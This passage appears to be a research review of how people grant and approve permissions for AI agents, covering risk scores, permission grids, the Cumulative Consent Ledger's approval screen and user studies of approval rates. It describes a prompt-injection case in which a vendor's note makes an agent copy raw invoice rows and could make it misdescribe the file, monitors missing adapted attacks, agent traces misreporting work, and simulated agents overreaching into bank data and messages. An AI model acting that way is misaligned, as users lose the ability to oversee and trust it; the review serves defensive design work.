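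A risk score gives users only a result, so they don't have to reason through the permissions themselves. In *Effective Risk Communication for End Users*, Chen, Gates and colleagues proposed computing a score from an app's permissions and displaying it while people are still comparing apps.

In *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk*, Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues (2020) tested a score of this kind in a working imitation of Android's app store. They recruited 60 people through a public library and a farmers' market and gave them tablets. Each person searched for flashlight, weather, photo and game apps, and chose four from each list of up to 16. Every app had a rating of one to five padlocks, with more padlocks for better privacy. The researchers did not explain the padlocks or mention security. They compared the choices with the apps' popularity in the real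 store.

| Category | Average padlocks, real store | Average padlocks, participants |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| Weather | 4.26 | 4.25 |
| Games | 4.93 | 4.93 |

The padlocks had the clearest effect on choices of photo apps. An editor with three padlocks ranked second in the real store but eleventh of twelve among the participants. For weather apps, the participants' choices also differed from the store's but were no safer on average. Almost all the flashlight apps had five padlocks, and the participants chose among them much as the store's customers did. The researchers concluded that the padlocks made choices more risk-averse overall, but only the photo results support this well. The study also had no comparison group using the same tablets without padlocks.

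The study does show why designers like scores. Participants looked at an app's permissions before only 7% of installations, although 22% said they always or almost always did. People who would never open the list would at least see a rating beside the app's name.

A rating summarizes an app's permissions together, but the user can't tell from it what might go wrong or check whether it is right. One padlock could mean a leaked passport or a leaked energy tariff. Ratings are also most useful for comparing products that do the same job with different permissions, but any assistant that answers mail has to read and send it. If they all got one padlock, the user would have nothing to compare. An assistant already at the bottom of the scale would also keep the same rating when the user added browsing, the fourth permission.

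Consequence categories are nearly as short as a score but also name the kinds of harm. "Deletes things: yes" would probably surprise the household user, who never granted a permission to delete, but the assistant can delete things by pressing buttons on websites where the user is signed in. The user can't check that answer without knowing how the assistant could do this, and the categories leave out amounts and limits. An assistant that can spend £5 gets the same "yes" as one that can empty an account. An assistant with broad permissions will get "yes" in every category, so adding the limit to the answer would be more useful, as in "Spends money: only with cards saved on websites".

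### Tables of effective permissions

The best evidence on showing people a combined result comes from file permissions in Windows XP. Each file had a list of rules about who could use it, and a person could belong to groups that had their own rules. *Expandable Grids*, a page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, gives the example of a user called wesley. He can write to a file because he belongs to a group that can, even though the settings under his own name suggest that he can read it but not write to it.

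*User interface dependability through goal-error prevention* (Reeder and Maxion, 2005) compared the Windows settings with Salmon, an interface that displayed the effective permissions. In an experiment with 24 users, Salmon raised accuracy as much as fourfold on a representative task. It also cut "goal errors", mistakes about what needs doing that people make when the interface leaves out information they need, by 94%.

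Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) put the effective permissions for a whole system into one grid in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*. People and groups run along the top, and files and folders run down the side. A green square means the person can do something with the file, and a red one means they can't. Yellow means the answer varies within the group or folder, which the user can open to see the detail. This is a good way to shorten a summary, because the yellow squares show where detail has been left out.

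The researchers tested the grid against the Windows interface with 36 people. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) lists the results for nine kinds of task, each in a small and a large version. Average accuracy across all 18 was 84% with the grid and 57% with Windows. On two of the tasks, nobody succeeded with Windows, while 61% and 89% of the people using the grid did.

As Bauer points out, however, the grid in this study came with another change. The researchers had also altered how the system resolved conflicts between rules, so the display may not have deserved all the credit. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, separated the two with 54 students from technical subjects, 18 for each version:

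| Display | When a rule for a group and a rule for one of its members conflict | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | A refusal wins | 33.3% |
| Grid | A refusal wins | 41.7% |
| Grid | The rule for the member wins | 70.4% |

The display added about 8 percentage points to accuracy, and the new way of resolving conflicts added almost 29. Eighteen people did six tasks each, so the display's gain was nine more correct results out of 108, which could easily be due to chance.

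On two of the six tasks, the grid alone did worse than Windows. One task asked participants to let a teaching assistant named Jana edit a file. Jana belonged to one group that could edit it and another that was denied access, and under the Windows method the denial overrode even a rule made for Jana personally. Participants with the grid could see Jana's red squares and click on them, but the squares stayed red. Only 11% completed the task, compared with 44% using the ordinary Windows interface. When the researchers let the more specific rule take precedence, a click turned the squares green and 89% succeeded.

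A household user could get stuck in the same way. After reading that the assistant can email any file to anyone, the user might want to prevent only that. If the product offers only a switch for each permission, the user has to stop the assistant from either reading files or sending mail. A summary is more useful next to a setting that lets the user change what the summary describes, such as a limit on who can receive mail.

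Salmon and the grid both summarized simple combinations of several rules about one person and one file. They did not follow what happens when a program uses the result of one permission to exercise another, as the household table must do for the online shop. The user could check the "Mail" and "Files" rows fairly easily, but would not understand the shop row without an explanation of the password reset. The students also had a correct answer to aim for, whereas the household user has to decide what the assistant should be able to do.

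### Personal examples and single sentences

A personal example makes an abstract permission concrete by using the user's own data. In two experiments on Android, researchers showed people who wanted to install an app the private information on their phone that its permissions would expose. The researchers concluded that such examples can draw attention to what matters for the decision and improve people's responses. The screens covered permissions to read data and did not explain what an app could do by combining them.

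The passport example in the first table goes further, because it needs both reading and sending. It is short, and the user can open the file to check that it is real. But a single example can make the danger look smaller than it is. The user might move the passport scan elsewhere and feel safe, although the assistant could still send the tax returns. To find a striking example, software also has to search the user's private files, which is odd to do before the user has agreed to let the assistant read them.

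*Styx* (Bal, Rannenberg and Hong, 2014) based its warnings on what apps did with people's data, including how often they accessed it. For the household assistant, such a warning might be "Household Assistant opened 340 of your messages last week, 12 of them from your doctor." This summarizes a pattern of use, which a list of permissions cannot do. It can't help when the user first grants permissions, because the assistant has not done anything yet, and it would miss a dangerous combination of permissions that nobody has used yet.

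In a proof-of-concept study, Bal and colleagues found that more meaningful warnings can increase trust in smartphone platforms and reduce privacy concerns. This doesn't show that people made better decisions, because greater trust is an improvement only if the apps are trustworthy.

Unlike these earlier displays, the sentence in the first table states an outcome that needs several permissions and isn't described in any of them. In 21 words, it gives the user the most important fact about the assistant. It leaves out the route through the web, the shop account, and how likely a leak is. The user also has to take it on trust unless the screen offers a way to check it.

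### The Ledger's approval screen

Hossain and colleagues designed their Cumulative Consent Ledger so that such a statement can be checked when the agent acts. Its monitor tracks what went into each file, and its approval screen shows the result. The invoice case illustrates the screen's four design principles. The user has told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent now asks to send report.csv.

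1. **Restate the user's intent.** The user's original instruction appears first, exactly as the user wrote it. The user may have given it many steps earlier and could misremember it.
2. **Bind to the exact action.** A card lists the tool, the file and the recipient, taken from the recorded action and not from the agent's description. If any of these details change after the user has reviewed them, the system checks again. Otherwise an agent could get approval to send one file and then send another.
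3. **Compose the consequence.** Directly above the buttons, a statement explains that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement does not call this a violation. The user compares it with the instruction at the top and decides.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Beside the card is a history of the file, which highlights the two events that support the statement. The user can open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows a gap.

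The Ledger connects the file at the end to the earlier event that matters for it. A complete log of the agent's actions would contain the same facts in the order they happened, but the user would have to notice that event near the middle of the log and make the connection themselves.

The statement in the invoice case would be just as true of the file the user wanted to send, because the agent also has to use the raw invoice rows to calculate the totals. To tell the two files apart, the user has to open the event in which the agent selected the raw rows. The statement could often be more precise, because the Ledger's records can show whether something was copied or derived in another way. The word "artifact" could also be plainer, and calling the recipient "the approved auditor" may reassure a user at the wrong moment. A better version might be "This file is a copy of the individual invoice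 rows. If you allow this, the auditor will receive it."

Hossain and colleagues also suspect that a single statement is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead. The household assistant's route into the shop account would probably need one of these too.

At grant time, the first two principles are harder to apply. There is no exact action to display, and the user may not have stated any restriction. The household user never told the assistant not to send the insurance policy to strangers, because the possibility never came up. But the screen could restate why the user wants the permission, then add what it makes possible with the earlier ones. For browsing, it might read:

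> If you let the assistant browse the web to compare energy prices, it could also get into your account at any shop that resets passwords by email, because it can read your mail.

The summary is 29 words long and covers only what browsing adds through password resets. It names the two permissions responsible, so the user knows which ones to reconsider. The user can check it by requesting a password reset from a shop and seeing where the link arrives.

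### Who writes the summary

Tool developers write most of the descriptions that users see today, and the quality is uneven. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, audited 878 descriptions of agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them, and all of these were for cybersecurity work. The same file instructs the agent and informs the people who are deciding whether to use the skill. Wen looked for four things that would help those people understand it:

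| Aid to understanding | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| What the skill works from, such as its inputs and tools | 92.1% |
| What result it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it does not apply | 51.4% |
| An example, such as a sample result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% (20 descriptions) |

If developers had included each aid independently of the others, about 5.7% of the descriptions would have had all four. The real share is less than half that, so descriptions with one aid tended to lack another, perhaps because different collections of skills follow different templates.

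The percentages are approximate because a program searched for headings and phrases, and Wen did not check its results against a person's reading. A phrase such as "does not" counted as a statement of limits, so some descriptions may have received credit for an unrelated sentence. The audit also measured what the descriptions contained, not whether anyone understood them. When Wen examined six of the skills more closely, only one gave a concrete example of its output. For the other five, a reader had to look at the code to find details such as what the output would contain, which household users could not do.

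Better descriptions would still not cover combined reach, because the developer of a mail tool doesn't know whether the user's agent can also read files or browse the web. The app that connects the tools has this information, so it is better placed to write the summary. But its maker may also want users to press "Allow", so users should be able to see who wrote the text. Many of the iPhone users Shen and colleagues studied thought explanations written by app developers came from the phone's system.

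A plain-language description written by the agent itself can be wrong. The agent has the user's request and a record of its own steps, and it can write fluently for someone with no technical training. But it may be mistaken about what it did, and a prompt injection that changes what an agent does can also change how the agent describes it. In the invoice case, the vendor's note led the agent to copy the raw rows into report.csv. The same note could have included an instruction to describe the file as "summary totals for the auditor". A user who relied on that description would have approved the request with more confidence than if there had been no summary.

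This is why the Ledger relies on a recorder outside the agent rather than on the agent's own account. An attacker can make the agent write any description of its actions, but the agent needs a tool call to send a file, and the recorder captures that call regardless of the description. Hossain and colleagues assume that outside content can steer the agent but can't change the recorder or the user's original instructions.

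An accurate record of events can mislead too, because it repeats names that the agent or a stranger chose. The agent chose the name report.csv, and a stranger can set up an email account under the name of the user's school. A summary should therefore describe a file by what went into it and give the sender's or recipient's full address, not only the name. Fixed sentences with blanks for the recorded details are clumsier than prose written by a second language model, but they are harder to manipulate, because the model would be reading names and text that an attacker may have chosen.

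When permissions are granted, there are no events to record yet, so the summary must rely on the tools' labels and on assumptions about the outside world. If either is wrong, the summary will contain a false statement, even if it is clearly written.

Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a summary that sounds certain but is wrong, and stop checking, so they insist that the screen show gaps in the evidence. If the household assistant's records are incomplete when it is about to reply to the school, the most accurate statement available might be "This message may contain information from your files. The app could not trace everything that went into it."

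## Whether showing the combined effect changes approvals

People may read an accurate, easily checked screen and still approve the same things as before. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the Ledger's approval screen on volunteers, alongside three other screens, one of which arranged the same facts differently.

### The Ledger's user study

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each volunteer allowed or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, which gave 960 decisions. Six of the actions broke a restriction that the agent's user had set, and the other six were harmless. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps.

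The simplest screen was a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also had the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The Ledger's screen had the same facts as the log, but it linked the events that mattered and stated their combined effect above the buttons. None of the screens showed volunteers whether an action broke the rules.

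The researchers measured the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of rule-breaking requests that people approved, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless requests that they approved. Both are needed because a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would look perfect on the unsafe approval rate alone, even though people would also be refusing every harmless request.

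| Screen | Unsafe approvals (of 120) | Legitimate approvals (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the Ledger refused more requests, both harmless and unsafe, than those with the conventional prompt, but they were also much better at telling the two apart. They approved harmless requests 61.7 percentage points more often than unsafe ones, compared with 36.7 points for volunteers with the conventional prompt. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though the screen showed every fact they needed.

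### More information and better organisation

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 points lower with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt. Most of that drop came from giving people more information, since the log alone lowered the rate by 22.5 points. The Ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points. Because the log and the Ledger contained the same facts, those 8.3 points are the study's estimate of the effect of organising the evidence.

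Of the 22.5 points, exact details of the action accounted for 11.7. The other 10.8 came with the log screen, which added both the user's instruction and the history of events. The instruction alone may have produced much of this second gain, because people can't spot a breach of a restriction they haven't seen. If so, designers could get a good part of the benefit by repeating the user's own words on the prompt, without tracking any files. The study had no screen that would test this.

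The Ledger's advantage over the log is less certain than it looks in the table. It amounts to ten decisions out of 120, and each volunteer made several of those decisions, so a few careless people in one group could account for it. A statistical model that allowed for differences between volunteers and between scenarios estimated the reduction in unsafe approvals at 7.9 points, with a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The Ledger's screen probably reduces unsafe approvals compared with a log, but the results are compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one.

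The Ledger's effect on approvals of harmless requests is also uncertain. Volunteers approved 103 harmless requests with the Ledger and 105 with the log. After adjustment, the approval rate was 1.7 points lower with the Ledger, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues therefore do not claim that the Ledger keeps legitimate approvals within five points of the log. They also describe their analysis as exploratory because they did not preregister it.

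The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the consequence summary. The Ledger's screen also has a card for the pending action, highlighted events and links to the evidence, any of which may have helped. A log with the right two events highlighted might have done just as well.

### Understanding, time and effort

The Ledger's volunteers understood the requests better with each richer screen, and they approved fewer unsafe ones. In the phone study by Shen and colleagues, understanding a request made much less difference to approvals, and most people who understood it still allowed it. But the phone users were deciding whether they minded sharing their location, which is a matter of personal preference. The Ledger's volunteers had a restriction to apply, so once they understood what an action would do, they could usually tell whether to approve it.

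Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger than with the log after adjustment, but this difference is uncertain, as it was for approvals, because the interval runs from 4.1 points lower to 14.8 points higher. Volunteers also decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger. The evidence for this is slightly stronger, since the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero.

However, the median decision took about twice as long with the Ledger as with a conventional prompt, and volunteers found the Ledger much more demanding. It scored 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, close to the log's 44.3 and well above the conventional prompt's 27.3. If the household assistant asked for approval 20 times a day, the user would spend about 11 minutes on the Ledger's screens, compared with about 5 on conventional ones. Someone trying to answer the school before work may be less willing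 to read that carefully than a volunteer in a 20-minute study.

The researchers also asked volunteers how confident they were in each decision and calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25. Volunteers scored 0.210 with the conventional prompt, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the Ledger, so those with the Ledger had the best sense of when they were right.

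### Where the summary did not help

If the Ledger's summary works by connecting an action to earlier steps, it should help most with cumulative violations. The researchers broke down the unsafe approvals by type. The types overlap, so the rows do not add up to 120.

| Type of violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
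| Cumulative | 29 of 80 (36.3%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| In a 12-step task | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 13 of 60 (21.7%) |
| Dependent on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |

The improvement was 8.8 points for cumulative violations and 7.5 points for local ones, which are visible in the action itself, so much of the benefit may have come from a clearer layout rather than the combined statement. The numbers are too small to settle this. The larger improvement in 12-step tasks fits the researchers' explanation better, since a long log is hard to piece together.

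The last row shows the least favourable result for the Ledger. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen, which fits Hossain and colleagues' suspicion that a single statement is too short for such cases. But volunteers with the Ledger did no worse on these cases than on unsafe requests in general, where they approved 24.2%. Volunteers with the log did unusually well, approving 23.3% compared with 32.5% overall. With only 30 decisions per screen, the log group may have been lucky, or these scenarios may have been easier to recognise for some other reason. Either way, the study offers no evidence that the summary helps with the most complicated cases, such as the household assistant's route into the shop account.

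### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different agent, reports less favourable results for displays meant to help people. The researchers tested how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The agent produces a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

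In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results using the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The trace recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

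The second study compared three ways to shorten the trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they recognised 65%. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but participants' comments help to explain the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A household user could make the same mistake with a summary such as "read the school's email, found the form, filled it in, replied", because each step sounds sensible even if the agent put the wrong child's name on the form. This is a reason to prefer summaries that state the result of an action over ones that list the steps.

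The researchers built their final display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross, and participants could click through to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old trace and four with the redesign. Half the answers were wrong.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the redesign and 271 with the old trace. Their accuracy rose only from 72.9% with the old trace to 77.1% with the redesign, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

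Their confidence changed more. They rated it from 1 to 7:

| Participant's judgment | Confidence with the old trace | Confidence with the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the redesign, people were about equally sure whether the answer they accepted was wrong or correct. The study is very small. The interval for the increase in false confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved on finding errors includes it, so the evidence that the redesign increased false confidence is slightly stronger than the evidence that it saved time.

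The Ledger's volunteers became better judges of their own accuracy, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the opposite among participants who wrongly accepted an answer. One likely reason is that their redesigned display could be wrong. The researchers wrote its notes by hand but followed the agent's trace, so participants saw a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the participants' confidence. The Ledger's screen has no ticks or verdicts, and its user study assumed that every statement on it was correct. Its good results therefore show how people do with an accurate summary, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study gives some idea of what happens when a well-organised display repeats a mistake.

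### Explanations that change people's minds

Explanations can also change what people think they should allow. *AI vs. you*, a Help Net Security news report on app permission research, describes people who supported unsafe decisions after reading a language model's reasons for them. In the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues studied 307 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their attitude to privacy in their own words, then decided whether popular phone apps should have access to things such as their contacts, camera or location. A language model made the same decisions based on each person's description. Participants then saw up to eight of the model's decisions with its reasons and said whether they agreed.

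In 611 cases, the person and the model had originally disagreed about whether to allow a request. After reading the explanation, people sided with the model in 48.6% of these cases, kept their own view in 42.1% and were unsure in the rest. The direction of the disagreement mattered a great deal:

| Person's first decision | Model's decision | Cases | Person then agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
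| Allow | Deny | 326 | 59.8% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 64.6% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27.3% |

People were about twice as willing to follow the model when its answer was to refuse a request as when its answer was to allow one. Still, in 60 cases, someone who had refused an app access later agreed that the app should have it. Some of these changes were safe because the original refusal was a mistake. For instance, an app can't make a phone call without access to the microphone.

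The news report gives no number for the unsafe changes, but the paper's other results suggest that they were a minority. The study included six requests that the researchers thought a person should clearly refuse. When the model and a participant disagreed about one of these, the model's answer was to refuse about 85% of the time. So in most of these disagreements, anyone the model persuaded moved towards the safer choice. In the other 15% or so, a fluent explanation could have talked a person out of a sound refusal.

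The study doesn't show whether people changed their minds because the model pointed out something they had missed or because its reasons sounded convincing. They may also have changed their minds just because they took a second look, and Groschupp and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered without an explanation. Participants also only said whether they agreed with a decision the model had already made, which is easier than reversing a real decision.

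One experiment suggests that explanations make people follow a model more without helping them judge it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. A quarter saw only that, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

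The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Participants followed the model's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, these explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones, which explains why accuracy did not improve. This happened even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right.

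In this experiment, the neutral explanations raised reliance the most. The most strongly worded ones did not raise it any further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A calm, factual tone on an approval screen may therefore not prevent over-trust, though a designer might expect it to.

Each of these explanations supported a particular answer, while the Ledger's summary states what went into a file and leaves the decision to the user. Marusich and colleagues also used prediction tasks in which nobody could look up the correct answer. Ledger users can open the events behind the summary, but this makes a difference only if they do.

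### Over-trust with and without a summary

The best argument for summaries is that, when based on recorded events, they at least give people something better to rely on than a familiar file name, a recipient they recognise or the agent's own description. Without a summary, people rely on those cues, and volunteers with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people seldom notice when an attacker has turned an agent they trust against them.

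The argument against summaries is that a wrong one leaves users worse off than a log would. People reading a log know they have to work out the answer and may feel unsure of it, whereas a summary such as "This file contains only the monthly totals" gives them no reason to keep looking. The log also puts the evidence in front of them. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether they notice.

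Until someone runs that study, the Ledger's results allow a rough calculation of how accurate summaries need to be. Suppose that people approve 24.2% of unsafe requests when the summary is right, as the volunteers did, and a share *w* of them when it is wrong. If *e* is the share of unsafe requests with a wrong summary, then:

unsafe approval rate = (1 − e) × 24.2% + e × w

With the log, people approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. In the worst case, people approve every unsafe request that has a wrong summary (w = 100%), and the summary is then better than the log only if the share of summaries that are wrong (e) is below about 11%. If a wrong summary is only as bad as a conventional prompt (w = 55%), the limit rises to about 27%. Both limits assume the Ledger's 8.3-point advantage is accurate, so they could easily be too high.

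In its ordinary test, the Ledger's monitor missed about 6% of violations outright, which is within both limits. But against attacks adapted to it, it failed to flag 25% of cumulative violations. Some of those may have been cases that the monitor reported as uncertain, which a screen could show to the user. But attackers will look for violations that the monitor misses, so a summary may be least accurate when someone is trying to deceive the user.

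The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people check, which depends on how much work checking takes. Hossain and colleagues draw on earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made an answer easier to verify, and their links to the evidence are meant to make verification easier. The trace study also linked each claim to its evidence, and participants used the links, yet they missed as many errors as before. They often checked the parts that were easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked a mistake elsewhere. A single statement about one file has fewer parts to overlook than a long list of requirements.

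On balance, a summary seems worth showing when an agent is about to act, if software builds it from reliable records rather than the agent's own account and marks what is missing. Even a good summary shouldn't be the only protection. When the Ledger's monitor blocked actions by itself, the test agents carried out forbidden actions in about 5% of attacks, a far smaller share than the volunteers approved. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and asking people about the cases it can't resolve, while showing them what evidence is missing.

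### Non-experts and grant time

None of these experiments tested a consequence summary on people like the household user. The Ledger's volunteers came from social media communities and were not selected for a lack of technical knowledge. All participants in the trace study worked for a technology firm and had some experience with agents. Non-experts might gain more from a summary because they would struggle most with a log, but they might also be less able to notice when the summary is wrong. These studies can't show which effect is larger.

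The Ledger study also took place entirely at action time, but the household user makes the first decisions at grant time. A search of 2025 and 2026 research on AI agents found no experiment that showed people the combined reach of several permissions at grant time and measured what they then approved. Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, do not report one. The search did not cover older work on phones and file permissions, which may include a relevant experiment. The padlock ratings in the imitation app store come fairly close, but they did not show people what an app's permissions allowed together.

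A few recent studies test part of the idea. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes a system that gives apps narrower access to a user's online accounts. In a survey, people saw either a conventional permission request or a narrower one for Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood that the conventional request would give the app full access to the data, and people were more willing to approve the narrower request. This suggests that the wording of a grant can change decisions before an app has done anything. But each request concerned a single app, and recognising that an app gets "full access" is much easier than working out what it could do by combining that access with access to something else.

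In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants set rules before an assistant began a simulated day of 18 actions, but no screen showed them what the assistant's abilities allowed in combination. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), Li, Khabra and colleagues let 16 people choose, at the time of the action, how far each permission should extend, for example to one folder instead of every file. The results cover which permissions participants chose and which design they preferred.

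The Ledger's results are hard to apply to the moment when a user connects a tool, because most of the improvement came from facts that don't exist yet at that point. But volunteers benefited far more from new facts than from a better arrangement of the same facts, and a summary shown at that moment would contain something new, such as how the assistant could get into the user's shop accounts.

The volunteers also had a written restriction that specified how to act on each new fact. The household user has no such rule about shop accounts, so after reading the summary, they would still have to decide whether a cheaper energy tariff was worth the risk.

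## Standing rules, automatic review and repeated prompts

The household user could decide about the shop accounts in advance by setting a standing rule, which allows a whole class of actions, refuses it, or requires the user's approval each time. If the rule is that the assistant may never spend money, the user doesn't have to judge each purchase later. They need to read the consequence summary carefully only once, when they set the rule, rather than at each of many approval prompts.

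### Rules that people set for themselves

Ting Yan's study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules in August 2026 on 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and evening chores. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

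The study compared three designs:

- **Case-by-case approval.** The person allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the person chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

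| | Case-by-case approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but they took time to set up, so the total time saved was small and uncertain.

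The 35 people in the standing-rules group set 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules stopped 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules prompted participants about the other 199, and they approved 133 (66.8%). So participants had just approved nine out of ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

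These participants lost protection mainly through their answers to the prompts, and the rules themselves did little damage. If they had approved the 199 actions at the same rate as the case-by-case group (40.3%), they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than that group did.

| Overreach action | Approved, case by case | Approved, automatic review | Approved, after an "ask" rule |
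|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

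Overreach is not always harmful, and some people may have welcomed the call to the airport. But leaving out that action barely changes the result. People with "ask" rules approved 60.7% of the other six actions, compared with 32.4% in the case-by-case group.

### Why they approved so much

Part of the difference arises because people who set "never" for private information were not asked about their messages, so the most cautious people are missing from the last column of the table. Their absence can't explain the 20.1-point difference in blocking, because that figure covers everyone in the group, including those whose "never" rules worked. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%) and for 12 of the 34 who approved case by case (35%).

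Tiredness is an unlikely explanation too, since people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the case-by-case group. The absence of prompts for trivial actions doesn't explain it either, because automatic review also removed many of those prompts, and people in the automatic review group approved only 46.1% of the overreach.

The categories were broad, which may explain why so many people chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, because every action of that kind in the simulated day was overreach. But the participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Yan suggests showing people some of the actions that a rule would send back to them, and how often that would happen.

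Some participants also seemed reluctant to commit themselves. Before the task, everyone had answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases, a person who later set rules gave the same firm answer to both examples ("do it automatically" twice or "never" twice), but they set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have felt that choosing "ask" was already a precaution. The study did not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling did not indicate how well a design protected them.

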